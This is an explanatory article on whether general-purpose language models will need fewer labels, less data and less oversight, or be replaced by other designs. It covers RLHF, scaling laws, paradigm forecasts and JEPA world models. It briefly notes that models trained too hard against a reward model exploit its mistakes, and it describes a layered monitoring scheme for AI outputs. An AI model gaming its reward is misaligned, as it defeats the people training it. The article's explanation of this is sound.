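# Will today's general-purpose AI models need less data and supervision, or be replaced?

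## What these models learn from, and what it would mean to replace them

A general-purpose AI model is a single trained system that people use for many tasks, such as writing, translation, programming and answering questions. Most of the leading ones today are large language models. Each is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Most use the transformer, a network design from 2017 that relates every item in a sequence to the others through a mechanism called attention. They take in and produce text as tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than a word.

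Some researchers and forecasters expect today's general-purpose AI models to keep improving while people supply fewer labels (the answers, ratings and demonstrations that a person attaches to training examples) and less new text, and check the results less. Others expect a different design, or a different way of learning, to replace these models. Both arguments depend on what the models currently learn from.

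### How developers make a current model

In the first stage, pre-training, developers train the network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The correct answer is the token the writer actually used, so nobody has to label the text, which is why researchers call the method self-supervised. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. The network learns grammar and a good deal about the world this way, but *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that it does not yet reliably do what a user wants. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, since web pages often do. People contribute hugely to this stage, mostly unwittingly, by writing the text, which developers then select and filter.

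Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Workers write good answers to sample requests, and developers train the network to produce those answers. The procedure is much the same as before, but it uses far less text, all of it chosen as worth imitating.

Then developers train on preferences. The classic account is that of Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who worked at OpenAI. Their contractors saw between four and nine answers to the same request and ranked them. The team used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score r. Training adjusts these scores until they predict the human choices by the rule

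P(a labeller prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean a coin toss; a wide gap means near certainty. In the last step the language model answers fresh requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the model close to its fine-tuned starting point, because a model that chases the score too hard starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes. No person takes part in this last step. A later method, direct preference optimization, drops the reward model and trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers, as *Large Language Models* (2026) explains. It still needs someone, or something, to supply the preferences.

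For some tasks, a program can score the model's answers by running its code against tests or comparing its final number with the known solution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as a way to improve performance where factual correctness matters, as in mathematics and programming. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) presents an open recipe that uses 14 automatically graded environments, covering tool use, code, software repair, instruction following, reasoning and formatting. At each step the model attempts 256 problems 16 times each, so programs grade 4,096 attempts before each parameter update. The team kept only problems that its starting models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, because identical scores don't show which attempt was better.

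Nobody rates individual answers in such training. People still have to build the environments, find the problems and decide what counts as solved, but the grader can then apply their judgement thousands of times. This kind of training already takes up a large share of computing power. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that over the past year, the stages after general pre-training have begun to match and overtake pre-training in the computing power they use. These later stages often consist of artificial reinforcement learning tasks and carefully chosen data.

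### Labels, data and oversight

"Less human input" can mean less of any of three things. Labels per new task are the human-marked examples a system needs before it can do a new job. Total human-made data is everything people wrote or marked that went into training. Human oversight is checking, correcting and approving, which for a finished system means monitoring what it does in use. One can fall while another rises, as three past systems show.

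ImageNet, a collection of photographs, was the standard training material for image recognition in the early 2010s. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 14,197,122 annotated images in 21,841 categories. The yearly competition built on it used a subset, which from 2012 had 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 categories, with between 732 and 1,300 images in each. To label each image, several paid online workers read a definition of the category and voted on whether the photograph showed the object. For each category, at least ten people voted on every image in an initial sample, and the organisers used those votes to set how much agreement the other images needed. Images of Burmese cats, for example, needed more voters than images of cats. Checks found that 99.7 percent of the accepted labels were correct. Adding another category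 on the same scale would have required several hundred more photographs and another round of voting.

Until about 2020, a pre-trained language model also typically needed further training on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples to do well on a single task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead put the examples into the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. They tested this on GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters, and left those parameters unchanged. They usually gave 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens the model could read at once. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3 percent with an instruction alone, 68.0 percent with one example and 71.2 percent with several. The last score matched the best systems of the time that had been trained specially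 for the task and, like GPT-3, could not look anything up. GPT-3 struggled on other tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

The number of labels needed for each task fell from thousands to dozens or none, but the total amount of human-made data did not fall. GPT-3 had already been trained on about 300 billion tokens of text, most of it written by people for purposes other than training a model.

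InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 successor to GPT-3, used far more deliberate labelling. About 40 contractors supplied demonstrations for roughly 13,000 prompts and rankings for 33,000, while another 31,000 prompts were used for reinforcement learning without any human label. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the 33,000 prompts correspond to between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. The work required of a user with a new task fell again, though, because a plain instruction could now often replace a page of examples. The labels covered many tasks at once, and their effect extended to other languages, in which the model could follow some instructions even though over 96 percent of the data was English. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the full-size InstructGPT to GPT-3 in about 85 percent of comparisons, and even preferred a version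 with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

A yes-or-no vote on a photograph takes much less work than a written answer, so going from a million labels to tens of thousands does not reduce labour by the same ratio. Preference labels are also less reliable than they look, since InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time. Fine-tuning datasets have also grown since InstructGPT. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) compares its 13,000 demonstrations with the millions of examples that modern systems often use, a mixture of human-written and synthetic (model-written) ones.

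None of these numbers measures oversight. A programming model whose only reward came from automatic tests may have needed no human ratings in training, but a company may still have an engineer read every change it proposes. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to become harder as systems outgrow their supervisors' abilities and companies deploy them more widely. They propose using a lightweight automatic monitor to check outputs and pass only the most suspicious cases to a more intensive review. Each output could then receive less attention even as the total work of supervision grows.

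### What more data buys

For total data there is a formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens. They then fitted one equation to the errors of all of them. It goes by the name of the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model they built to test their conclusions:

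L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss at the end of pre-training, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Lower is better.
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training.
- E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is never fully predictable.
- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size, and B/D^b the extra loss from limited training data.
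- A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers estimate from the training runs. The exponents a and b (α and β in the paper) set how fast each penalty shrinks.

The published value of b is 0.28, so doubling the data cuts the data term by about 18 percent (2^−0.28 is about 0.82). Halving the term takes 2^(1/0.28) times the data, or about 12 times. Halving it again takes another factor of 12, for a total of roughly 140 times the original data.

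That value of b is probably too low. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph, refitted the equation and got 0.366. One of the original lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. With the corrected exponent, doubling the data cuts the data term by 22 percent, and halving the term takes about 6.7 times the data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which fits the law to a different collection of text and forces the two exponents to be equal, gets 0.353, which means halving the term takes about seven times the data. Seven is a better estimate than twelve, though returns diminish steeply with either.

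The data term is also small for a large model. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On the corrected fit, its predicted loss is about 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor E, 0.08 comes from limited size and a little under 0.08 from limited data. Doubling the training text would lower the predicted loss by less than one percent. The loss alone does not show how much a reduction of that size would change the model's abilities.

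The law is mainly used to divide a computing budget between model size (N) and the amount of training text (D). The computation required grows roughly as 6 × N × D, and Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that N and D should grow in equal proportion. Chinchilla, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, beat Gopher, which was four times larger and used the same amount of computation but about a fifth of the text. The equal-proportion rule has held up well. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), another re-analysis of the published graph, supports it but widens the claimed margin of error more than fortyfold. The equation is less reliable for forecasting the loss itself. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the equation's predictions deteriorate as the target run gets larger than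 the runs used to fit it.

Developers now often deliberately train on well over 20 tokens per parameter. A ratio of 20 minimises the loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a company that expects heavy use will therefore train a smaller model on much more text. This is another way total data can rise while labels per task fall.

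The formula also shows what it would take for future models to need less data. With D fixed, making a model bigger shrinks the size term but not the data term. To reach the same loss with much less text, developers have to change the constants, which depend on the architecture, training method and kind of text. Better text seems to help. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which higher-quality data lowered the best ratio of tokens to parameters. The formula does not cover labels, reinforcement learning or whether enough text exists.

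### What would count as replacement

People who predict that current models will be replaced may mean any of three levels of change. At the mildest, developers might keep the transformer but replace some of its attention layers with another kind, producing a hybrid model. A larger step is a new architecture, such as a network that has no attention but still learns by predicting text. The deepest change is a new way of learning, such as acquiring knowledge mainly by acting and seeing what happens, or continuing to learn after release. Architecture and learning can change separately, since a transformer could learn in a different way and a new network could go through the same three training stages as GPT-3's successors.

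Two papers from Google DeepMind show how much the word "paradigm" blurs these levels. Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm by three ideas: scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn them into capabilities, and finding algorithms that make both more efficient. The definition does not mention the transformer, but it covers tool use and agents (models that software lets act over many steps), and one of its two central examples is game-playing software that combined reinforcement learning with search. They use "paradigm shift" to mean that the field abandons all this for something else.

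A year later, Genewein and colleagues defined the current paradigm much more narrowly, as pre-training large transformers on human-generated data, fine-tuning them in several rounds, and keeping their parameters frozen once training ends. They separate evolutions of this approach from true paradigm shifts. Evolutions include much longer memory, learning that continues during use, and training agents in interactive settings. Their examples of shifts are only guesses, and include completely new architectures, pre-training by reinforcement learning, explicit world models (learned models that predict how a situation will change, including after an action), and hardware that imitates spiking neurons.

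The table applies both definitions to the same events. The entries for the 2025 definition are inferred from its wording, since Shah and colleagues do not discuss these cases.

| Event | Level of change | Shah and colleagues (2025) | Genewein and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers with a fixed-size memory, such as Mamba, take over from attention | Component or architecture | Continuation | Evolution |
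| Models keep learning after release | Way of learning | Continuation | Evolution |
| Reinforcement learning replaces text prediction in pre-training | Way of learning | Continuation | Paradigm shift |
| Systems plan with an explicit, learned world model | Architecture, way of learning or both | Continuation | Paradigm shift |
| Spiking networks on brain-like chips take over | Architecture and hardware | Continuation, if they still learn at scale | Paradigm shift |

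The two definitions differ because they serve different purposes. They hardly reflect rival camps, since Samuel Albanie, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg co-wrote both papers. Shah and colleagues wanted a safety plan that would survive changes in technique, so they chose a definition broad enough to cover almost any system that learns from large amounts of computation. Under that definition, "the current paradigm will continue" is a fairly safe prediction, but it is little help in judging whether transformers will last.

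The narrower definition is also imprecise. Genewein and colleagues count a topic as an evolution partly because a large community already works on it with frontier-scale models, so an idea could change from a shift to an evolution just by becoming popular. The paper already puts world models in both categories. It lists explicit ones among the possible shifts, and a page later treats robust internal ones as a research direction within the current paradigm.

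Suppose the leading model of 2030 is a transformer that learned mostly by trial and error in simulated environments, with human text in a minor role. Forecasters who had bet on the transformer, on a paradigm shift in the 2026 sense, or on continuation in the 2025 sense would all win their bets.

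## The case that current models will need less human input and stay dominant

A forecaster who expects today's approach to last has to believe that it will not stall and that nothing will overtake it. Shah and colleagues argue for both in their April 2025 safety plan. They look only as far as 2030, because they doubt that anyone can estimate computing power and data much further ahead, though they expect the paradigm to outlast that date. They make six claims:

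1. Past gains in capability came from more computation, more data and more efficient algorithms.
2. All three can plausibly keep growing at their recent rates until 2030.
3. That growth will still bring meaningful gains.
4. The current paradigm has a head start in money and expertise.
5. As long as it delivers progress, developers have less reason to invest in anything else.
6. No alternative comes close to it in promise or speed of progress.

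Claims 4 and 5 are about incentives. The other four are empirical, although 2 and 3 are forecasts.

### The evidence behind the six claims

The computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. Algorithms also improved, and between 2012 and 2019 the number of operations needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network, fell by a factor of 44. For language models, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Scaling experiments like Chinchilla's, which deliberately vary model size and data, make it reasonable to infer that larger inputs caused better results, though both could in principle have risen for some other reason.

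Shah and colleagues base their case for growth up to 2030 on a 2024 analysis by Sevilla and others of whether a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would be possible by then. The analysis covers four possible obstacles: electricity, chips, training data, and the minimum time a signal takes to pass through a very deep network. None of them rules the run out, though it would need a data-centre campus of one to five gigawatts or several sites working together. Fourfold yearly growth in training computation would still be exceptionally fast. Mobile phone adoption only doubled each year at its fastest, and genome sequencing grew 3.3-fold. Sevilla and others argue that such a run could be worth paying for because wages make up more than half of the world's output, which makes the reward for automating work enormous. A year later, Genewein and colleagues still thought that growth could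 continue to the end of the decade. They multiply the yearly gains from cheaper hardware (1.5 times), rising investment (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times) to estimate that effective computation grows roughly tenfold a year.

The claim that adding computation will keep improving models is an extrapolation, and capability trends since 2025 are the best test of it. Shah and colleagues would be surprised if more computation stopped helping, but they call their support for this view "reasonable", while they call the historical claim strongly supported.

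Current models have a head start in data centres, chips and trained people. The cost of training a frontier model grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024, and developers commit such sums years in advance. They chose their equipment for the current paradigm, so a different one would probably use it less efficiently. Universities and companies have trained a large workforce in the current methods, and AI courses on Coursera alone drew 6.8 million enrolments in 2023. Research on an unproven alternative is riskier and takes longer to earn a return, and a switch could leave expensive equipment idle.

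These incentives to ignore alternatives would disappear if scaling stopped improving models, so claim 5 cannot support claim 3. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that a cheaper method becomes more attractive as costs grow 2.4-fold a year, or about eightyfold in five years. They still expect the current paradigm to draw the vast majority of investment.

Shah and colleagues' claim that no rival is close is weaker than it sounds, because they define the current paradigm very broadly. Their examples of a rival are software that hardly learns at all and computer emulations of human brains. They concede that their argument is "not decisive", since science has seen many paradigm shifts and they cannot know everything that is under development.

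None of the six claims is about labels. In the same paper, however, Shah and colleagues predict that one kind of human work, oversight, will decrease. They expect AI systems eventually to do most of the intellectual work of AI safety, including helping people judge the output of systems more capable than humans. Even with that help, they expect good judgements to stay expensive.

### The bitter lesson

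The best-known argument that human input tends to become unnecessary is Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation win in the end, by a large margin. He attributes this to the steadily falling price of computation. Researchers usually plan as if their computing power will stay about the same, and if it did, the best way to improve a program would be to build in what people know about the task. But within a few years much more computation becomes available, and a simpler method that can use it overtakes the carefully designed one.

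Sutton draws his examples from four fields. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go some 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning then relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, researchers abandoned hand-designed detectors of edges and other features. Sutton finds that in each field researchers built in knowledge that helped at first, progress then leveled off, and the breakthrough came from scaling up search or learning.

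In Go, this reduced the need for human data as well as human design. Shah and colleagues note that the first program to reach superhuman strength had trained on human games, while a later version reached it by training only against itself. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can score every game.

Sutton chose his cases to illustrate a lesson, and he doesn't count the fields in which built-in knowledge kept its advantage. He also objects only to researchers writing their own ideas about a problem into the system, not to all human input. He accepts the use of "huge training sets", which he credits with part of the success in speech recognition. The essay doesn't mention transformers. It favours whatever method makes the best use of growing computation, so it supports transformers only as long as they are that method.

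### What generality costs

Sutton noted that vision networks still contained one human idea, convolution. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across an image, which builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The network does not have to learn these assumptions, called inductive biases, from examples.

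A year later, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues removed most of them in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They cut each image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and fed these to an almost unmodified transformer as if they were words in a sentence. The network starts training with no information about which patches are neighbours and has to learn this.

When trained on the 1.3 million images of the standard ImageNet set without strong measures against overfitting, the transformer scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size, a widely used family of convolutional networks. The team then repeated the comparison on random subsets of a Google collection of 303 million labelled images. A small transformer did much worse than a comparable ResNet when both were trained on 9 million images, but better when they were trained on 90 million or more. A larger transformer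 trained on the full collection reached 87.8 percent accuracy on ImageNet with about a fifteenth of the computation used by a big ResNet, which reached 87.5 percent after training on the same images. That ratio overstates the transformer's advantage, because the two training procedures differed in other ways. In a controlled comparison, the transformer needed between a quarter and half as much computation as ResNets.

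So the more general design made better use of computation, but only after training on far more data. Its effect on the need for labels is less clear. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tested their models on 19 further tasks with only 1,000 labelled examples each. The largest transformer averaged 77.6 percent and the ResNet 76.3, while the next-largest transformer tied with the ResNet. Both designs could manage with so few labels mainly because of large-scale pre-training, which here used 303 million labelled images. When the team replaced those labels with a self-supervised task, predicting hidden patches, a smaller transformer reached 79.9 percent on ImageNet. That was two points better than training from scratch but four points worse than labelled pre-training, so in 2020 vision still lacked a self-supervised task that worked as well as next-word prediction did for language.

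*Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) recounts that ResNets later reached similar accuracy with modern training procedures, and that the developers of DeiT, a transformer, disputed the need for such enormous pre-training sets. Better training can evidently make up for some missing data and some of the difference between architectures.

### Would a replacement interrupt progress?

Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the current approach is not enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at roughly human level in all areas. They expect the approach to evolve in ways that supply at least some of what is missing, and they consider true paradigm shifts nearly impossible to predict.

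In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander tries to estimate when new AI paradigms will arrive. He is responding to people who argue that AGI must be far away because language models will never become AGI. Alexander grants the premise for the sake of argument but says the conclusion doesn't follow, since the next paradigm could arrive soon.

His estimate uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's law: the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a precise version in 1993. Suppose the present is an ordinary moment in the life of something whose age is t. Then t is equally likely to be any fraction of its total lifespan. The thing will last at least x more years exactly when that fraction is no larger than t/(t + x), so

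P(it lasts at least x more years) = t/(t + x).

The chance that it ends within x years is the remainder, x/(t + x), which reaches 25 percent at x = t/3 and 50 percent at x = t. The transformer, introduced in 2017, was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a 25 percent chance of a successor within three years and a 50 percent chance within nine. For deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 percent at a little over five years and 50 percent at sixteen.

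He therefore argues that even people who think AGI needs a change as big as deep learning should give that change a 25 percent chance of arriving within about five years. Although the easy discoveries may be gone, he thinks the rule probably overestimates the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate and AI systems will increasingly help them.

This argument gives only limited support to the view that the transformer will stay dominant, because Alexander is defending continued progress with or without it. The rule gives about a one in three chance of a successor by the end of 2030. In his view, new paradigms have historically allowed scaling to continue after an old method stopped turning computation into results efficiently. A successor to language models would most likely start where they stop and improve at the same rate, so he thinks that extrapolating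 current progress may work even if language models fail.

### Does the rule apply?

*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) explains a flaw in Gott's derivation. The fraction argument holds for someone who does not yet know the thing's age. Once they know it is t, the chance of it lasting x more years is S(t + x)/S(t), where S(T) is the prior probability that such a thing lasts at least T years. This equals Gott's t/(t + x) only if S(T) falls in proportion to 1/T. That assumption is sensible for a phenomenon with no known natural timescale, and Caves would restrict Gott's rule to such cases.

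In his baseball example, the Chicago White Sox had gone 79 years without winning the World Series as of 1996, and Gott's rule gave them a 10 percent chance of winning by 2005. Treating them as one of 30 equally good teams gives 26 percent. They won in 2005. One win proves little, but the second forecast was better founded because it used what people knew about how often a team wins.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) offers a better justification for applying the rule to paradigms. It shows that the pattern arises even if the yearly risk of ending is constant, provided that nobody knows how large the risk is. With a risk rate r, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−rT). Averaging this over every possible r, with equal weights, gives a result proportional to 1/T, as the rule requires. A long life so far is evidence that r is small. The rule is a fair starting point for someone who knows nothing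 about AI research except when the paradigm began. Better information, such as how well the existing candidates perform, should take precedence.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten raised a more basic objection, that the forecast depends on when somebody makes it. In 2018, when the transformer was one year old, the rule would have given even odds of a successor within a year and only an 11 percent chance that the transformer would last another eight years, as it did. The reply is that the forecast should change, because each year of survival is new evidence. That is right if people apply the rule at random moments, but they often start asking about a technology because it is new, and then the rule predicts replacement too early. This objection carries less weight now that the transformer is nine years old.

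The choice of what to count makes a bigger difference. Alexander lists several landmarks on the way to current models, and each one produces its own forecast:

| Landmark | Year | Age in 2026 | 25 percent chance of an equal advance within | 50 percent chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before answering | 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback | 2022 | 4 | 16 months | 4 years |
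| Transformer | 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer neural network | 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |

Alexander reasonably answers that the right row depends on how much a sceptic thinks is missing, so a sceptic who wants only a modest addition should expect it sooner. The dates are debatable, though. One reader asked what had happened in 2010 and suggested using ResNet, from 2015, instead, which would lower the 50 percent point for deep learning to eleven years. Another pointed out that the question is about the gap between repeated events, which a lifespan models imperfectly, but doubted that any sensible alternative would give much more than a decade or two.

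Even if the dates are right, the rule estimates only when the next advance of a given size will come, and that advance may not supply what current models lack. If they cannot retain what they learn from experience, for example, a revolutionary way of generating video would count as a new paradigm but would not fix that. The 25 percent figures are therefore too high for the particular breakthrough a sceptic has in mind, unless the faster pace of research makes up the difference.

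### Who inherits the data centres?

Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander expects no such delay with the next new method, because developers spent most of those years scaling up, and the computing power now exists. A laboratory willing to bet on a new method in 2030 could give it enormous resources immediately.

Shah and colleagues assume nearly the opposite when they argue that a new paradigm would struggle to use hardware bought for the current one, so the two arguments for continuity conflict. If a successor can easily use existing data centres, the current paradigm's head start is worth less. If it cannot, replacement is less likely but would cause a longer interruption.

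How much of today's hardware and software a successor could use depends on what it computes. The vision transformer spread partly because it could reuse efficient transformer software almost unchanged. Earlier vision models with specialised forms of attention were efficient in theory, but nobody had scaled them well on existing chips. A new training method for ordinary neural networks would be able to use most of today's equipment, but brain-like spiking networks, one of Genewein and colleagues' examples of a possible paradigm shift, might be able to use little of it.

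Alexander's claim that a successor would start where its predecessor stopped fits the vision case well. The largest vision transformer scored 88.55 percent on ImageNet, against a previous record of 88.5, with about a fifth of the training computation. The "at the same rate" part of his claim has less support, since his own list has a 43-year gap between multi-layer networks and modern deep learning. Computation was scarce for most of that time and is plentiful now, so a repeat is less likely, but the gap still shows that the next big idea can take a long time to arrive.

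Alexander thinks a stall would bring a few months of confusion while labs tried out ideas they already had. One of his readers thought 6 to 12 months was more realistic, with the delay spread out because developers could keep improving an old base model through later training stages. Another reader expected AI investment to crash, which would remove the resources a successor is supposed to inherit. The reply was that investors had waited when scaling seemed to stall in 2024, and that demand for existing models would support some construction anyway, though a halt of several years would hurt the economy.

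### Merit or momentum

Heavy spending on transformers shows that investors expect them to be profitable. Nobody has spent as much on another design, so the spending doesn't show that one would do worse with the same money.

Computer vision is the best available test of how well a head start protects a design, since convolutional networks had one there much like the one transformers have now. They had dominated the field for decades and had mature software and expertise behind them, yet within a few years they lost to the vision transformer, which did better in controlled comparisons. This suggests both that the transformer earned its position and that a better design could take it away. Vision transformers also benefited from tools that language researchers had already built. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) reports that optimisations in newer Nvidia chips then widened the transformer's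 lead over convolutional networks, and that many improvements from vision transformers can be carried over to convolutional networks only with more computation.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten proposed small laboratories as another test. They cannot afford to compete on scale, so they have every reason to try something else, and they should be finding a much better method if one is within reach. Others replied that a method can be efficient in a small experiment and still level off below the best current models. The vision results suggest that small experiments can also undervalue a method that does better at scale. A small laboratory that had compared the two designs on ImageNet's 1.3 million images alone would have had good reason to stay with convolution.

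## The case that a different way of learning will replace them

The best-known critics of large language models object more to how the models learn than to the transformer architecture. Today's models learn mostly from what people have written, and their parameters stop changing at release. Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks in the late 1980s, thinks AI systems should learn mainly by watching the world, while David Silver and Richard Sutton think they should learn mainly by acting in it. Other critics say that current training needs too many examples, or that intelligence also requires explicit rules.

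### Predicting a description instead of the pixels

LeCun accepts that language models are getting very good at writing code, but he told Wired that this will not lead to human-level intelligence, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. He thinks text is easier to predict than video because a language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens and can give each one a probability, while nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. A model that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

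In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts a representation of the missing input, meaning a set of numbers that describes it, and never reconstructs the input itself. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a large version for video that they built with LeCun at Meta. Each training step works like this:

1. Software cuts a video clip into blocks two frames long and 16 pixels square, and hides some of them.
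2. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into representations.
3. A second network, the predictor, takes these representations, along with markers for the hidden positions, and predicts a representation for each hidden block.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder computes the representations that the predictor should have produced.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the encoder and predictor to reduce the difference.

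In symbols, training minimises

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁,

where x is the clip with blocks missing, y is the video whose hidden parts the model has to predict, Δ marks the hidden positions, E is the encoder, P the predictor and Ē the slow copy. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of numbers. As in next-word prediction, nobody has to label anything.

The slow copy, Ē, is meant to prevent a failure called representation collapse. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) explains that if the encoder gave every clip the same numbers, the predictor would always be right but the representations would be useless. Ē's parameters are therefore a moving average of the encoder's past parameters and are never updated directly from the prediction error.

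Because the encoder learns its own representations, it can leave out details that the predictor cannot predict. *OmniRAS* (2026), which applies the method to surgical video, gives the examples of smoke and reflections on wet tissue. Leaving these out frees capacity for the arrangement and movement of instruments and organs. In *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found some experimental support for LeCun's reasoning. Predicting representations held up better when the observations contained unpredictable material and when the planning tasks were harder.

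However, a JEPA's progress is harder to measure than a language model's. A language model's loss compares its predictions with fixed text, but a JEPA's targets change as its encoder learns. *OmniRAS* warns that the loss can fall without any improvement in the representations, so researchers have to test them on separate tasks. That makes it harder to produce a forecast like the Chinchilla scaling law, which extrapolates from the training loss.

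### What V-JEPA 2 can do

Assran and colleagues trained encoders of up to a billion parameters on more than one million hours of internet video and a million images. They froze the encoders and trained small classifiers on top of them for six tests of recognising objects and movements. More data, a larger network, longer training and higher resolution together raised the average score by 4.0 points to 88.2 percent. Another test was to predict what a person in a kitchen would do one second later. The system's five best guesses included the right action 39.7 percent of the time, averaged over the types of action, compared with 27.6 percent for the previous best system, which used a much larger language model.

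To build V-JEPA 2-AC, a version for robotics, the team kept the encoder frozen and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. The videos included failures and had no task descriptions or rewards. The predictor learned to use the current frame, the arm's position and a proposed movement to predict the representation of the next frame.

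A person gives the robot a task by supplying a photograph of the desired outcome. The system tries out 800 possible movements in its predictor and measures how close each predicted representation is to that of the photograph. It then generates new candidates near the best ones, and does this for ten rounds. The arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the system plans again.

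The team tested V-JEPA 2-AC in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a system that learns to imitate movements recorded under human control. Octo had trained on over a million robot recordings, compared with 23,000 for V-JEPA 2-AC.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
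| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The robot succeeded more often at placing objects than at grasping them, even though placing an object includes grasping it. One likely reason is that the team supplied two intermediate photographs for the placing tasks, which broke them into easier steps. Ten trials also leave a wide margin of error. The researchers moved the camera by hand until they found a position that worked, and they left picking and placing without intermediate photographs to future work.

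Meta's researchers also compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, a video-generation model trained on 20 million hours of video. Cosmos took four minutes to plan each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and never completed a pick-and-place task. This is the best evidence for LeCun's claim that predicting pixels is wasteful for a robot. But Meta's own researchers adapted Cosmos to control the robot, and they knew of no earlier attempt to do this, so more work on Cosmos might narrow the gap.

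V-JEPA 2 changes less about current models than LeCun's rhetoric suggests. Its encoder and predictor are both transformers, and the team connected the encoder to a language model to answer questions about videos. If the method replaced next-word prediction as the main way of learning, models could still be transformers. They would need few labels, but people would still have to film a great deal of video, and at least some would have to steer robots.

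### What LeCun's group has produced since

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a $3.5 billion valuation. The published work around him since then consists of small models and partial fixes. According to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*, VL-JEPA, a December 2025 model for images and text with 1.6 billion parameters, matched the best 2-billion-parameter models on visual understanding with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which LeCun co-wrote, presents a 15-million-parameter JEPA that learns directly from pixels. The model planned up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pre-trained networks and remained competitive with them on various control tasks.

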